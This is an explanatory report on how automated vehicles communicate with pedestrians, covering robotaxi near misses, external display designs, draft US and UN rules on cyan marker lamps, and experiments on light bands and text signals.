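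Assertive driving can also go wrong without causing a crash. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a video that San Francisco supervisors watched in October 2023, in which a Cruise taxi accelerated towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, braked briefly and then swerved around them. Nobody was hit, so the incident would not appear in a collision count, but the women could not tell from the taxi's motion which way it would go.

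### The toddler in Noe Valley

The case of the two-year-old who fell in front of a Waymo taxi in August 2026 is harder to judge. According to her father's account in Maxwell's article, the taxi had been standing at a stop sign and began to move into the junction just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her pushchair to put himself between her and the taxi, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Waymo says the taxi had detected them both and had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it.

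Waymo's claim that the car would not have hit her is plausible because the car started from a standstill. If it had moved 3 m while accelerating at 1.5 m/s², it would have been travelling at about 11 km/h and could have stopped in just over a metre, so stopping 4 m away would have left plenty of room. An entry in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) calls the event a near miss, but the text is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence about the car's speed.

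But avoiding contact is only part of yielding. If the car was 5 m from the girl and travelling at 11 km/h when it began to brake, her father had less than two seconds to decide whether it would stop. He had seen a waiting car start to move towards a child on the ground. By his account, it also displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to find out whether it would. Intervening was a reasonable response to the car's motion, even if the software had already commanded a stop.

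The more important question is why the car moved off while a toddler was still crossing. It may have predicted that she and her father would be out of its way by the time it reached them, which would often be right for two adults. Small children fall, stop and turn back more often than adults do. Waiting until she had reached the kerb would have delayed the car by a few seconds, and there was little reason to hurry on Sanchez Street, which is part of the city's Slow Streets network, where many people walk.

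Comparing a log of the car's speed and planned path with video of the father would show whether the car had stopped before he moved. If it had, its braking was adequate, but its decision to start was still questionable. To find such cases before someone is hurt, an operator should record every time a pedestrian runs, jumps back or shields another person in front of one of its cars, even if the car stops with room to spare.

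## The external signals that have been built, and the rules on them

The father in Noe Valley said the Waymo taxi was displaying a signal that it was yielding when he ran in front of it. Companies and researchers have built many such signals. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) cites a taxonomy that uses 18 parameters to describe 70 designs. The differences that matter most to a pedestrian are the message, the medium, who the signal is for and where on the vehicle it appears. Regulators have concentrated on a simpler device, the ADS marker lamp, which is blue-green and shows that a vehicle is driving itself but not what it will do.

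### Status, detection, intention and instruction

An external signal can show that a vehicle is driving itself, that it has detected a pedestrian, or that it is about to yield or move off. It can also instruct the pedestrian to walk or wait. None of these messages implies the others. A car may detect a pedestrian at the kerb and still drive on because it has priority, or it may stop for a red light without having detected them.

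People's preferences among these messages vary. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, describe live demonstrations of a level 4 vehicle, where pedestrians and cyclists cared more about whether it had detected them than about its intentions. Participants in a parking garage trial rated intention as more important. The task may explain the difference, because people in the garage had to say whether they would cross in front of an approaching car, and knowing that it had detected them would not have been enough to decide.

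Rouchitsas and Alm list 20 controlled studies of external signals. Ten of them tested at least one design that gave pedestrians advice or an instruction, and only five included sound.

### Designs in each medium

The table gives one design for each medium. Most of the descriptions come from Rouchitsas and Alm. They found no published controlled tests of the company prototypes they described, including designs from Drive.ai, Jaguar Land Rover, Semcon and Volvo.

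| Medium | Design | What people see or hear | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Drive.ai van | "Waiting for you to cross" on side panels | The car is yielding |
| Symbols | Cardboard sign on a test car's bumper | Green walking figure or red raised hand | Instruction to go or stop |
| Light band | AVIP, at the top of the windscreen | Lit section that widens or shrinks | Automated, about to yield, about to start |
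| Projection | Mercedes-Benz F 015 | Zebra crossing on the road | Invitation to cross |
| Eyes | Jaguar Land Rover prototype | "Eyes" that turn to the pedestrian | Detected and yielding |
| Face | Semcon Smiling Car | Smile on a front display | The car is yielding |
| Sound | Volvo system | Targeted ultrasonic sound, with coloured lights | The car's intentions |

Text needs the least explanation, if people can read the language and the letters are large enough. Someone with normal eyesight can just make out a letter whose height is about 1/700 of its distance, which is 7 cm at 50 m. Someone whose eyesight is half as sharp needs letters about 15 cm high at that distance. At that size, "Waiting for you to cross" is about 2.1 m long on one line, which is wider than most cars, while "Walk" is about 35 cm long. Short instructions are therefore tempting because they fit, although "Stopping", which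 describes what the car is doing, would also fit.

Symbols avoid the language problem but can be ambiguous. A walking figure may mean the pedestrian should walk, as it does at a traffic light, or that someone is already crossing, as it does on a warning sign. Drive.ai displayed a crosswalk symbol beside its text, which removes most of the ambiguity for people who can read the text.

Light bands are visible from farther away than text, but people have to learn what they mean. In AVIP, the Autonomous Vehicle Interaction Principle, the middle of a light strip stays lit while the car drives itself. The light spreads to the full width when the car is about to yield and shrinks back when the car is about to start. The direction of the movement shows whether the car is about to yield or start, so a pedestrian who only glances at the strip while it is fully lit has to know what that state means.

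The F 015, a 2015 concept car, used a laser to project a zebra crossing onto the road in front of it. Mitsubishi's system projects animations of the car's intended path, emergency stops and opening doors. Projections are hard to see in daylight. A projector that spreads 2,000 lumens over 6 m² of road adds about 330 lux, whereas a bright overcast sky supplies 10,000 lux or more, so the projected area would be only about 3% brighter than the road around it. A laser can concentrate its light in narrow lines, but projections are still much easier to see at night.

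Eyes on a car are meant to replace the eye contact that some pedestrians seek from drivers. Jaguar Land Rover's prototype uses its headlights as eyes, and researchers at the University of Tokyo have fitted a golf cart with two large motorised ones. Motorised eyes have an advantage over eyes on a flat screen, which seem to look at everyone in front of them when they look straight out. Even well-aimed eyes show only where the car is "looking", so the designer still has to decide whether a gaze means that the car will stop. Semcon, a Swedish engineering company, chose a smile to signal that the car will stop.

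Sound can reach people who are not looking at the car. An ordinary loudspeaker also reaches everyone else nearby, while an ultrasonic one can aim a narrow beam of audible sound at one person. American and UN rules already require electric cars to make an artificial noise at low speed so that people can hear them, but this noise does not indicate whether the car will yield.

Placement determines who can see a visual signal. A parked car can easily hide a display on the radiator grille, and people beside the autonomous vehicle cannot see it. An adult can see a roof display over most parked cars, but a small child standing right behind one cannot. A parked car may hide a projection on the road from both the adult and the child.

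### Why "Walk" is riskier than "Stopping"

An egocentric message such as "Walk" tells the pedestrian what to do, whereas an allocentric one such as "Stopping" only describes what the vehicle is doing. If a driverless taxi stops in the kerb lane of a road with two lanes in each direction and displays "Walk", a pedestrian could step out and be hit by a car in the next lane whose driver cannot see her past the taxi. The taxi's operator would have told her to cross even though it controlled only the taxi.

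A pedestrian injured after a taxi's message told her to cross could argue that she reasonably relied on the instruction. In somewhat similar cases, American courts have disagreed about whether a driver who waves someone through is liable if another car then hits that person. "Stopping" is easier to defend because it describes only the taxi's own motion, which the operator can check against the wheel speeds. The operator could still be liable if the message was false, and a pedestrian may take a true one as permission to cross.

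Another problem with instructions is that different pedestrians near the same vehicle may need to do different things, which is why Rouchitsas and Alm recommend avoiding them. "Walk" may be right for an adult at the kerb but wrong for a child on the far side who would have to cross in front of oncoming traffic, while "Stopping" is true for both.

Some messages do not fit clearly into either category. "Waiting for you to cross" describes the vehicle, but two people on opposite kerbs may each think they are "you". A projected zebra crossing has no words, but it copies a road marking that gives pedestrians priority, and it binds only the car that projects it. Lyft's concept for window displays includes "safe to cross", which is a statement and not an order, but it is the riskiest of these messages because it implies that the whole road is clear.

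Colours have a similar problem. The parking-garage trial used red lights for "not stopping" and green for "stopping", so pedestrians were meant to read them like traffic lights. Someone who thought the green light applied to the car could conclude that it was about to go. Rouchitsas and Alm cite a recommendation for turquoise, partly because it has no other use in traffic.

### Signals on driverless vehicles today

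Waymo's Jaguar taxis have a display on the roof dome that can show different images in different directions. When a taxi yields, people in front of it see moving white and grey blocks, and drivers behind see a yellow walking figure. The figure represents the pedestrian ahead and may discourage drivers from overtaking. The blocks are harder to interpret without an explanation, but they are not an instruction to cross. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi uses lights and directional sound to signal to people outside.

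Such signals can be fitted to existing kinds of vehicles. Drive.ai used its text panels on a public shuttle service in Texas in 2018, and they displayed "Person Driving" when a human had control. Without that message, a pedestrian who saw the panels would assume that the van was driving itself.

Driverless trucks mainly have to warn drivers. When Aurora's trucks stop on the road, they flash amber beacons on the cab so nobody has to get out to place warning devices. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds* reports that Aurora used the beacons on 34 trucks over three months, with no reported crashes while the beacons were on. That was less than ten hours in total, far too little to show whether they prevent collisions.

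### The American proposal for marker lamps

The ADS marker lamp has the narrowest message of all these signals, and its rules are the most advanced. SAE International, which defines the levels of automation, published a recommended practice for the lamp, J3134, in 2019. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The cars had Drive Pilot, the company's level 3 system. According to Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*, Mercedes was also the first company allowed to test the lamps in Germany, and new rules will cover the Czech Republic too.

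On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed adding the lamps to the American lighting standard as an option. The lamps could be on only while an automated driving system controls the vehicle and nobody inside is expected to watch the road, so a car with level 2 assistance could not use them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the available information insufficient to require the lamps. The comment period ended on 25 November, and the rule is still a proposal.

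### The draft UN regulation

The UN text comes from a task force of GRE, the working party on vehicle lighting. The table compares its 2026 drafts with the American proposal.

| | American proposal | UN drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green (turquoise) |
| Position | One or two lamps at the front, at the rear and on each side | Front and rear; sides still under discussion |
| Minimum height | 15 inches (38 cm) | 25 cm |
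| Switching | On only when no occupant has to monitor the road | Automatic, on only when the system is driving |
| Flashing | Not allowed | Japan proposes a ban |
| Required? | No | September draft applies only if lamps are fitted |

The June specification, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), comes from GTB, an international group of lighting experts. It gives brightness in candela (cd), the unit for how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction.

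| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Front lamp | 50–300 cd | 10–125 cd |
| Rear lamp | 20–120 cd | 4–42 cd |

The range for front marker lamps in daylight is wide enough that a 300 cd lamp at 98 m looks as bright as a 50 cd lamp at 40 m, because the light reaching the eye falls with the square of the distance. UN rules require a daytime running lamp to produce at least 400 cd, eight times the minimum for a marker, so a pedestrian facing a car with bright running lamps could easily overlook a marker at the lower limit.

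GTB's June text made front and rear lamps mandatory, but its September draft instead sets requirements for lamps that a manufacturer chooses to fit, and tentatively states that countries may still prohibit them. In UNECE's *ADS marker lamps*, the task force's chair proposed that the lamps must stay off when a vehicle drives itself in a country that does not allow them. A car entering such a country would turn its lamps off while still driving itself, so people cannot assume that a car without lit marker lamps has a human driver.

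The ban on flashing was still unsettled in the spring, when UNECE's *TF AVSR* listed pulsating light as an open question, along with a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which restricts the lights vehicles may show. In September, Japan proposed in UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) that the lamps shine continuously and change brightness only to dim at night. This is sensible, because people could mistake a flashing turquoise lamp for the blue light of an emergency vehicle, and manufacturers might use different flashing patterns to mean different things.

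But requiring a steady lamp rules out several designs that researchers have tested. One roof display showed constant turquoise for automated driving, flashed when the vehicle was approaching and used a sweeping light when it was yielding. If turquoise becomes the colour for automation status alone, a signal for yielding will need another colour or a clearly different shape. The American proposal also prohibits extra cyan lamps along the body, which limits how far a manufacturer could extend the marker into a light band.

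Japan's proposal would let the marker share a position with the turn signal if the marker turns off while the signal on its side is flashing. A pedestrian on that side, who may be about to cross the car's path, would then lose sight of one marker as the car prepares to turn. Side lamps would reduce this problem, but Japan would make them optional.

The task force met on 7 September and scheduled a final meeting for 22 September to prepare an informal document for GRE's October session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). That session was due to run from 20 to 23 October. If GRE accepts the text, the UN's vehicle regulations forum must still vote on it, and it can't take effect until at least six months after that. Japan had wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when it expected the broader regulation on automated driving systems to be complete. For now, whether a vehicle may use the lamps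 depends on national rules.

### Rules on other lights and projections

The legal position of other external lights is less certain. UN experts are working on a principle of "prohibited if not allowed", under which authorities could not approve a vehicle with a type of lamp that the rules do not mention. A compromise text that UNECE recorded in April 2026 would permit additional lamps that meet national requirements. The experts postponed the official document to April 2027. If the principle is adopted, the manufacturer of a light band that signals when the vehicle is yielding would need either a new UN rule or permission country by country.

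Regulators have been cautious about turn signals projected onto the road. In October 2025, GRE adopted a proposal to allow simple straight-line patterns, but only at speeds below 15 km/h and not together with the hazard lights. Driving Vision News' *关于光源类别通用规范的综合决议 (R.E.5)* (2025) reports that the UK maintained its reservations and wanted cyclists consulted. GlobalAutoRegs recorded by April 2026 that GRE would continue considering the matter at its next session, after representatives of vulnerable road users had raised concerns. A projected zebra crossing like the F 015's is a much bigger step than a turn signal because it appears to change who has priority.

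China has proposed a narrow, flashing spotlight that follows a pedestrian at risk, to warn the pedestrian and show the driver where to look. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal with accident data in which crossing pedestrians made up the largest share of night-time crashes, about 32% with an obstruction and 19% without. The spotlight cannot reach someone still hidden behind the obstruction. The evidence cited for it is positive customer surveys, which do not show that it prevents crashes.

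### What the marker lamps are for

Japan's proposal gives three purposes for marker lamps: social acceptance, easier traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. Enforcement is the most convincing for level 3 cars, because a police officer who sees someone watching a film in the driver's seat needs to know whether the car is driving itself. At a GRE session recorded in UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025), the chair, France, Japan and the suppliers' association CLEPA also supported making the lamps visible from all directions, for pedestrians as well as police.

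Pedestrians could benefit in a similar way. The interviews in Leeds, Munich and Athens showed that some of them rely on eye contact with the driver. When a level 3 car is driving itself, the person behind the wheel may look straight at a pedestrian but have no influence on whether the car stops. If pedestrians learn what a marker means, it could warn them not to rely on that look. A marker adds less on a driverless taxi, because the large sensors and empty front seat already show that the car is driving itself.

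The lamp looks the same whether the car is about to stop or drive past. It would be dangerous for a pedestrian to take it to mean "this car has detected me." Even a car that has detected a pedestrian may not stop in time, as happened in Tempe, where a test car detected a woman but braked too late. Public information about the lamps should therefore explain that they don't show whether the car has detected a pedestrian or will stop.

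OICA, the carmakers' organisation, opposes making the lamps compulsory. In a position paper summarised in UNECE's *UN R48*, it says that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic. It also warns of people targeting automated vehicles, cargo robbery, risks to children, cyberattacks and fake lamps. The risk of attack is a weak objection to lamps on robotaxis, which are already easy to recognise. It is stronger for trucks and private cars, because a lamp could show a thief which ones will stop for anyone who stands in front of them. Fake lamps could be dangerous if people come to trust marked cars more, because they would also trust an ordinary car whose driver had fitted the lamps.

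### How marking changes people's behaviour

A marker could make pedestrians more careful around an automated car, or it could encourage them to step out in front of it because they expect it to stop. The yielding game in the previous section predicts that they will step out, because a marker removes much of the doubt about whether the car will stop. People did set off sooner in the German trial by Harkin and colleagues, but too few of them recognised the car as automated to test this prediction.

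Rouchitsas and Alm review two trials that asked people how safe they felt near automated and manually driven vehicles. In the parking-area trial of the turquoise roof display, most people said they felt safer with the manually driven vehicle, whether or not the display was present. Participants in the AVIP trial also felt safer with a manually driven car. Knowing that a car is automated may therefore make people uneasy, which could lead them to leave a larger gap. Neither trial shows that a steady marker lamp would have that effect, because both systems also signalled the car's intentions.

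Japan has reported two experiments on how people perceive different lamp layouts. In April 2025, when SAE (2025) updated GRE on its review of J3134, Japan also presented a survey of drivers' opinions on whether the lamps are needed. Such studies can help regulators choose a visible design and assess demand for it, but they do not measure whether the lamps change how pedestrians cross.

In a Korean project, trust in automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%, and the share of people who considered them safe rose from 21.6% to 37.3%. The project tested projections and displays with messages, for example that the vehicle was yielding, so these increases don't show the effect of marking a vehicle as automated. Greater trust makes people safer only if the vehicle is trustworthy.

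An operator could settle much of the question by switching the lamps on and off at random on otherwise identical cars and comparing how pedestrians behave. If 20% of pedestrians step out before an unmarked car has stopped, researchers would need about 1,100 encounters with the lamps on and 1,100 with them off to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A large robotaxi fleet could record that many quickly, but the trial would have to run for months to show how people behave once they are used to the lamps. It should also include level 3 cars, because pedestrians can tell from a robotaxi's roof sensors that it is automated even when the lamps are off.

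## Experiments with one signalling vehicle

Pedestrians cannot tell from a marker lamp alone whether the car will stop. Most experiments on external signals test a more informative message in the simplest setting, where a single automated vehicle correctly signals that it is yielding. Researchers record whether a pedestrian crosses sooner or feels safer than without the signal.

### How researchers test a signal

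In a video study, people watch clips of an approaching car and either press a key when they would cross or rate how willing they are to cross. Cui and Oca (2025), in *The Impact of External Human-Machine Interfaces on Pedestrian Crossing Intention*, showed 60 adults simulated cars with and without a yield signal. The signal had the largest effect at a zebra crossing. Such studies are cheap and can include many people, but viewers face no physical risk when they say they would cross.

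In virtual reality studies, participants wear a headset, look around and hear the car, and in some studies they walk. Researchers can test gaps that would be too dangerous on a road, but any virtual collisions depend on the researchers' assumptions. For example, in *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (Almeida, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), participants pressed a button to cross, and the researchers assigned each crossing a fixed walking speed of 1.38 to 1.82 m/s, so nobody could run or jump back.

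On a test track, people see a real car brake in daylight, though they know the researchers will not let it hit them. Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*. A Wizard-of-Oz test can come closer to ordinary traffic. Loew and colleagues, for example, had 30 people encounter a test car in a real crossing situation and compared three light signals with no signal. Some trials use passers-by as participants, and Rouchitsas and Alm warn that the results of these trials may not apply to pedestrians in general. *Pedestrians’ Interaction with eHMI-equipped Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 38 articles by Man, Huang and colleagues, found that researchers often rely on virtual reality and video, which leave out much of the complexity of a real street.

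The most common measure of behaviour is crossing initiation time, the delay before a person sets off. Some researchers measure the delay from when the previous car has passed and others from when the participant first looks at the vehicle, so the times are comparable only within a study. Another measure is the smallest gap people accept in front of a moving car. In a 2018 Wizard-of-Oz trial with 24 people, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues found that a "self-driving" sign made no significant difference to that gap. Questionnaires measure trust and how safe people feel.

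These measures are poor substitutes for counting injuries. A pedestrian who sets off half a second sooner in front of a car that is stopping anyway saves time, but the earlier start prevents no collision. Almeida and colleagues themselves caution that a statistically significant change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a real change in crash risk.

Measuring the displays' effect on injuries directly would take an enormous trial. If an operator fitted displays to half its fleet and they prevented a quarter of pedestrian injury crashes, researchers would need about 220 such crashes among the cars without displays to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At Waymo's rate of 7 in 271 million miles, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 8.5 billion miles.

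### The first trials

In one of the earliest field experiments, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested two displays on 50 people. One advised them to walk or wait, and the other showed the vehicle's speed. Neither significantly changed how long people took to decide. Although 76% said they had seen the display, only 12% said it had influenced them. The researchers concluded that people probably decided by the size of the gap.

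Trials in virtual reality were more encouraging. Also in 2017, Chang and colleagues gave a virtual car headlights that turned like eyes towards the pedestrian when the car was going to stop. The average decision time fell from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds, a modest effect of about a third of the standard deviation. Differences between people therefore affected decision time much more than the eyes did.

*External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a survey of the arguments for and against these displays, relies mainly on an experiment by de Clercq and colleagues (2019) for evidence that displays improve performance. De Winter also worked on that experiment. Its 28 participants, mostly young men living in Germany, stood beside a virtual road and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Some cars drove past at 50 km/h. Others began braking 35 m from the participant,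 at 3.5 m/s², and stopped 7.5 m away. The cars had no display or one of four: front brake lights, a moving light bar, a smiley, or text reading "WALK".

Participants felt safe for 65% of the 8.4 seconds in which a yielding car with no display approached and stood still. The four displays raised this to between 74% and 76%, with no significant difference between them. The displays made no difference when the car did not yield, but they never changed during its approach, so they gave no new information.

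### What a display adds once the car brakes

De Clercq and colleagues also varied when the signal changed, which lets readers separate the effect of the display from that of visible braking. The table averages the four displays and converts the percentages into seconds.

| When the signal changed | Share of time people felt safe | Gain over no display |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 65% | |
| At 20 m, after braking had begun | 70% | 0.4 s |
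| At 35 m, as braking began | 76% | 0.9 s |
| At 50 m, before braking began | 79% | 1.2 s |

At 20 m the car had been braking for about 1.3 seconds and had slowed to 34 km/h, so people could already see much of what a signal would add. A signal at that point brought only about a third of the benefit of the earliest one.

The early signal has an advantage over early braking because it does not slow the car. To give the same notice by braking, the car would have to start at 50 m instead of 35 m, and would stop about a second later. But a pedestrian who sets off as soon as the early signal appears is crossing in front of a car still travelling at 50 km/h, and until the car brakes, the signal is the only evidence that it will stop.

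Almeida and colleagues found a gain of similar size in January 2026. In their simulation, 41 adults in Portugal each decided 144 times whether to cross between an ordinary car and an automated one that followed 2 to 4 seconds behind. The researchers told participants beforehand that a steady light band on the automated car meant it was yielding and a flashing one meant it was not. When the car yielded, participants started crossing 0.50 seconds sooner with the light than without it.

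Much of that half second may be due to the light coming on before the car braked. The light came on when the car was 35 m from the pedestrian, and braking began at 25 m, between 0.7 and 1 second later depending on the car's speed. The trial therefore does not show how much the light would add if both began together.

The result for the flashing light is more relevant to safety. When a car travelling at 35 km/h left a 3-second gap and did not stop, 37% of participants crossed in front of it without the light and 23% with it. At 50 km/h, the car was still about 42 m away when the gap opened, so the light had not yet come on, and the percentages were almost the same (42% and 40%). This makes it more credible that people were responding to the light at the lower speed. There were too few virtual collisions to show whether the light also prevented any.

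The researchers report that the light did not increase perceived safety. This is weak evidence, because the question they describe was about how comfortable people felt crossing in front of automated vehicles in general, rather than how they rated the car with and without the light.

### Text, symbols and light bands

Pedestrians who meet a signalling car for the first time have had no training. On the first encounter in de Clercq and colleagues' trial, people felt safe for longer with "WALK" than with any other display. The time they felt safe rose significantly over nine encounters for the smiley, light bar and brake lights, but was high from the start for the text.

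After the trial, the researchers showed participants still pictures of the displays and asked whether they would feel safe crossing. The table gives how many of the 28 participants answered yes.

| Display | Car yielding | Car not yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 27 | 1 |
| Smiley | 22 | 1 |
| Moving light bar | 17 | 4 |
| Front brake lights | 18 | 7 |

The answers in the right-hand column are more worrying, because a person who acted on them would step in front of a moving car. These participants had also had practice. The brake lights probably did worst because they were green while the car kept its speed, and many people associate green with permission to go. Participants' preferences did not match how well they understood the signals. Eight people chose the light bar first, seven chose the text and seven chose the smiley.

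Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) compared more designs in an online video experiment with 1,434 people. People felt safer crossing when the signals were green or cyan than when they were red. Signals on the bumper or roof worked better than those on the windscreen. For yielding cars, "WALK" had the strongest effect, followed by "WILL STOP" and then a light bar.

The most easily understood message is also the riskiest, because it is an instruction. De Winter and Dodou say experts are divided over such messages. Supporters argue that an instruction is safe if the vehicle can establish that it is safe to cross, as a pedestrian traffic light does. But a traffic light also stops the other cars, which a display on one vehicle cannot do. "WILL STOP" is a better compromise, because it is still text but does not imply that other traffic will stop.

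Text requires focused attention, and a short message can still be ambiguous. De Winter and Dodou cite an experiment in which people were unsure whether "GO" described the car or instructed the pedestrian. They also cite cases in which people mistook light signals for sensors. The smiley results above do not show how well people would understand other symbols on a car, such as a walking figure or a raised hand.

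In the newest light-band trials, the researchers explained the signals to participants, so the trials did not test whether people understand them without training. The trials also disagreed on what the signals meant. Flashing cyan meant that the car would not stop in the experiment by Almeida and colleagues, but blinking cyan meant that it would stop in a second 2026 experiment, described next. A person who had learned that cyan means the car will stop could walk in front of a car that uses it to mean the opposite. The proposed rules for marker lamps would give almost the same colour a third meaning.

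### One light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Cyclists and drivers will also see the signals a vehicle gives to pedestrians. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one design could serve all three groups. They put a light band on all four sides of a virtual car that pulsed slowly in cyan when the car gave way.

Forty people aged 21 to 30 took all three roles. As pedestrians, they walked across a two-lane road. As drivers, they turned left at a junction where three cars each had to wait for another. As cyclists, they rode straight on where automated cars were turning right across their path. They did each task with and without the light in each of three settings: undisturbed, with bystanders, and with another road user crossing their path. Each person did 18 runs in total.

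The ratings in the table are averages over all roles and settings.

| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

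Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can suit everyone. The ratings support this, but behaviour differed by role. With the light, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, while pedestrians' timing did not change significantly. The cyclists' delay may be reasonable, since it can be sensible to ride more slowly past a turning car. Cyclists also looked at the automated cars more with the light, except in the setting with bystanders.

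One likely reason pedestrians did not set off sooner is that the light came too late. The band blinked when the car intended to yield, according to one passage in the paper, or when it had fully stopped, according to another. Some participants complained that the signal came at the last second. The researchers now recommend signalling 3 to 5 seconds before the car would arrive.

Second, some pedestrians may not have waited for the signalling car. It was due to stop after 18 seconds, but pedestrians entered the road after an average of 14.4 seconds in the undisturbed setting and 13.4 seconds with bystanders. If the researchers measured both times from the start of the scene, many people must have used an earlier gap. A cyclist crossing their path delayed pedestrians to 18.1 seconds, which was a larger effect than the light had on drivers or cyclists.

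The higher ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The paper states that participants did not learn what the signal meant, but its appendix includes an instruction telling them that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before the other runs, participants read that the cars would not communicate through a display. They therefore knew what the researchers were comparing, which could have influenced their answers. Even with the explanation, one participant wrote that the light "would maybe need an explanation that blinking means the AV waits". The automated car always yielded, so the trial could not test whether people would notice when a car that was going to drive on gave no signal.

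### A display that responds to the pedestrian's intent

A fixed signal appears even when the pedestrian has already understood the car. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a display that appears only when the car's and the pedestrian's plans seem to conflict.

The software first calculates how much a person would have to speed up or slow down to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car. If the car will get there in T seconds, and the person is d metres from that point and walking at speed v, the required acceleration is

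a = 2(d − vT)/T²

Suppose a person walking at 1.4 m/s is 4 m from the point where their path crosses the car's. If the car will arrive in 2 seconds, the acceleration the person needs to arrive at the same time, a, is 0.6 m/s². They would have to hurry, so they will probably wait. If the car will arrive in 4 seconds, a is −0.2 m/s², so the person would get there first and will probably cross. The software makes the same calculation for the car. A classifier trained on 275 encounters filmed by drones at intersections then predicts whether each will go first or give way. It was right about 95% of the time for pedestrians and 96% for cars.

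The software next converts the distance from each dividing line into a number between 0 and 1, called s₁ for the pedestrian and s₂ for the car here. A high value means that this party tends to go first. The cooperation score is

C = s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁)

If the two values were independent probabilities of going first, C would be the probability that exactly one party goes. With values of 0.95 and 0.05, C is 0.905, and the display stays off because the two agree on who goes first. With 0.6 for both, C is 0.48. When C is below 0.9, because both would go or both would wait, the display shows "WALK" if the car will yield and "DON'T WALK" if it will not.

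Sun and colleagues tested the system in virtual reality with 32 people, whom they asked to cross as quickly as they safely could. They compared it with no display and with a display that always came on when the car was 25 m away. In the first scenario, the automated car approached at 25 km/h, began braking 15 m away and stopped 2.5 m short. A human-driven car approached in the other lane.

| Automated car yields | No display | Fixed display | Adaptive display |
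|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Length of the whole encounter | 10.1 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Perceived safety (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Reported attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Both displays clearly made people set off sooner, but the evidence for adapting the signal is weaker. By a standard test on the published averages, the 0.65-second difference in initiation time between the two displays could easily be due to chance, though the difference in encounter length is less likely to be. The adaptive display also came on in every run of this scenario, so it differed from the fixed one only in its timing.

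People looked at the car for about the same share of the encounter with no display (58%), the fixed display (57%) and the adaptive display (55%). The researchers conclude that the adaptive display reduced distraction, because people spent less total time looking at the car, but the encounter was also shorter. People's own reports of how well they attended to their surroundings are better evidence that the fixed display drew attention away from other traffic.

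In the second scenario, the automated car did not stop. The adaptive display came on in only 17 of 32 runs, because most people could see from the car's steady speed that it was not yielding. Participants began to stop after 2.2 seconds with this display, compared with 3.0 seconds with the fixed display or no display.

The human-driven car in the other lane matters most for safety here. Sun and colleagues measured the time between when the pedestrian and that car would have reached the point where their paths crossed. A shorter time means a closer encounter. The middle half of the values lay between 2 and 5 seconds without a display, 1.4 and 3.8 with the fixed display, and 1.7 and 4.5 with the adaptive one. The researchers describe the adaptive display as clearly safer, which is fair compared with the fixed display, but it seems to have left people a smaller margin from the human-driven car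 than having no display.

On a real street, the adaptive display would also depend on error-prone detection and crossing prediction, whereas the simulation supplied everyone's exact position. A blank display would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the car and the pedestrian agree or that the car has not detected the pedestrian. A display that always shows what the car is doing avoids that problem but shows some unnecessary messages.

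### Whether displays are needed

de Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external displays. The main one is that pedestrians already manage with motion cues, and that drivers seldom use gestures that a display would have to replace. The ghost-driver trials support this. So do two studies in real traffic that the survey cites. Cefkin and colleagues found that pedestrians often did not notice a light strip on the car, and Shutko and colleagues found that people did not look at the vehicle more often when it had a signal.

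The survey also objects that designers cannot agree on what the displays should look like, and that displays may distract, confuse or encourage overtrust. The disagreement is a reason to delay fitting displays widely, but a standard could resolve it, as one did for brake lights. Overtrust is more serious, and researchers cannot measure it in trials where the signal is correct.

De Winter and Dodou argue that an automated vehicle has planned its next action before its motion reveals it, so a display can give pedestrians information that no human driver provides today. De Clercq and colleagues' results show that people use this information. The benefit is mostly that pedestrians can tell sooner what the vehicle will do, and it depends on the signal coming before or with the braking.

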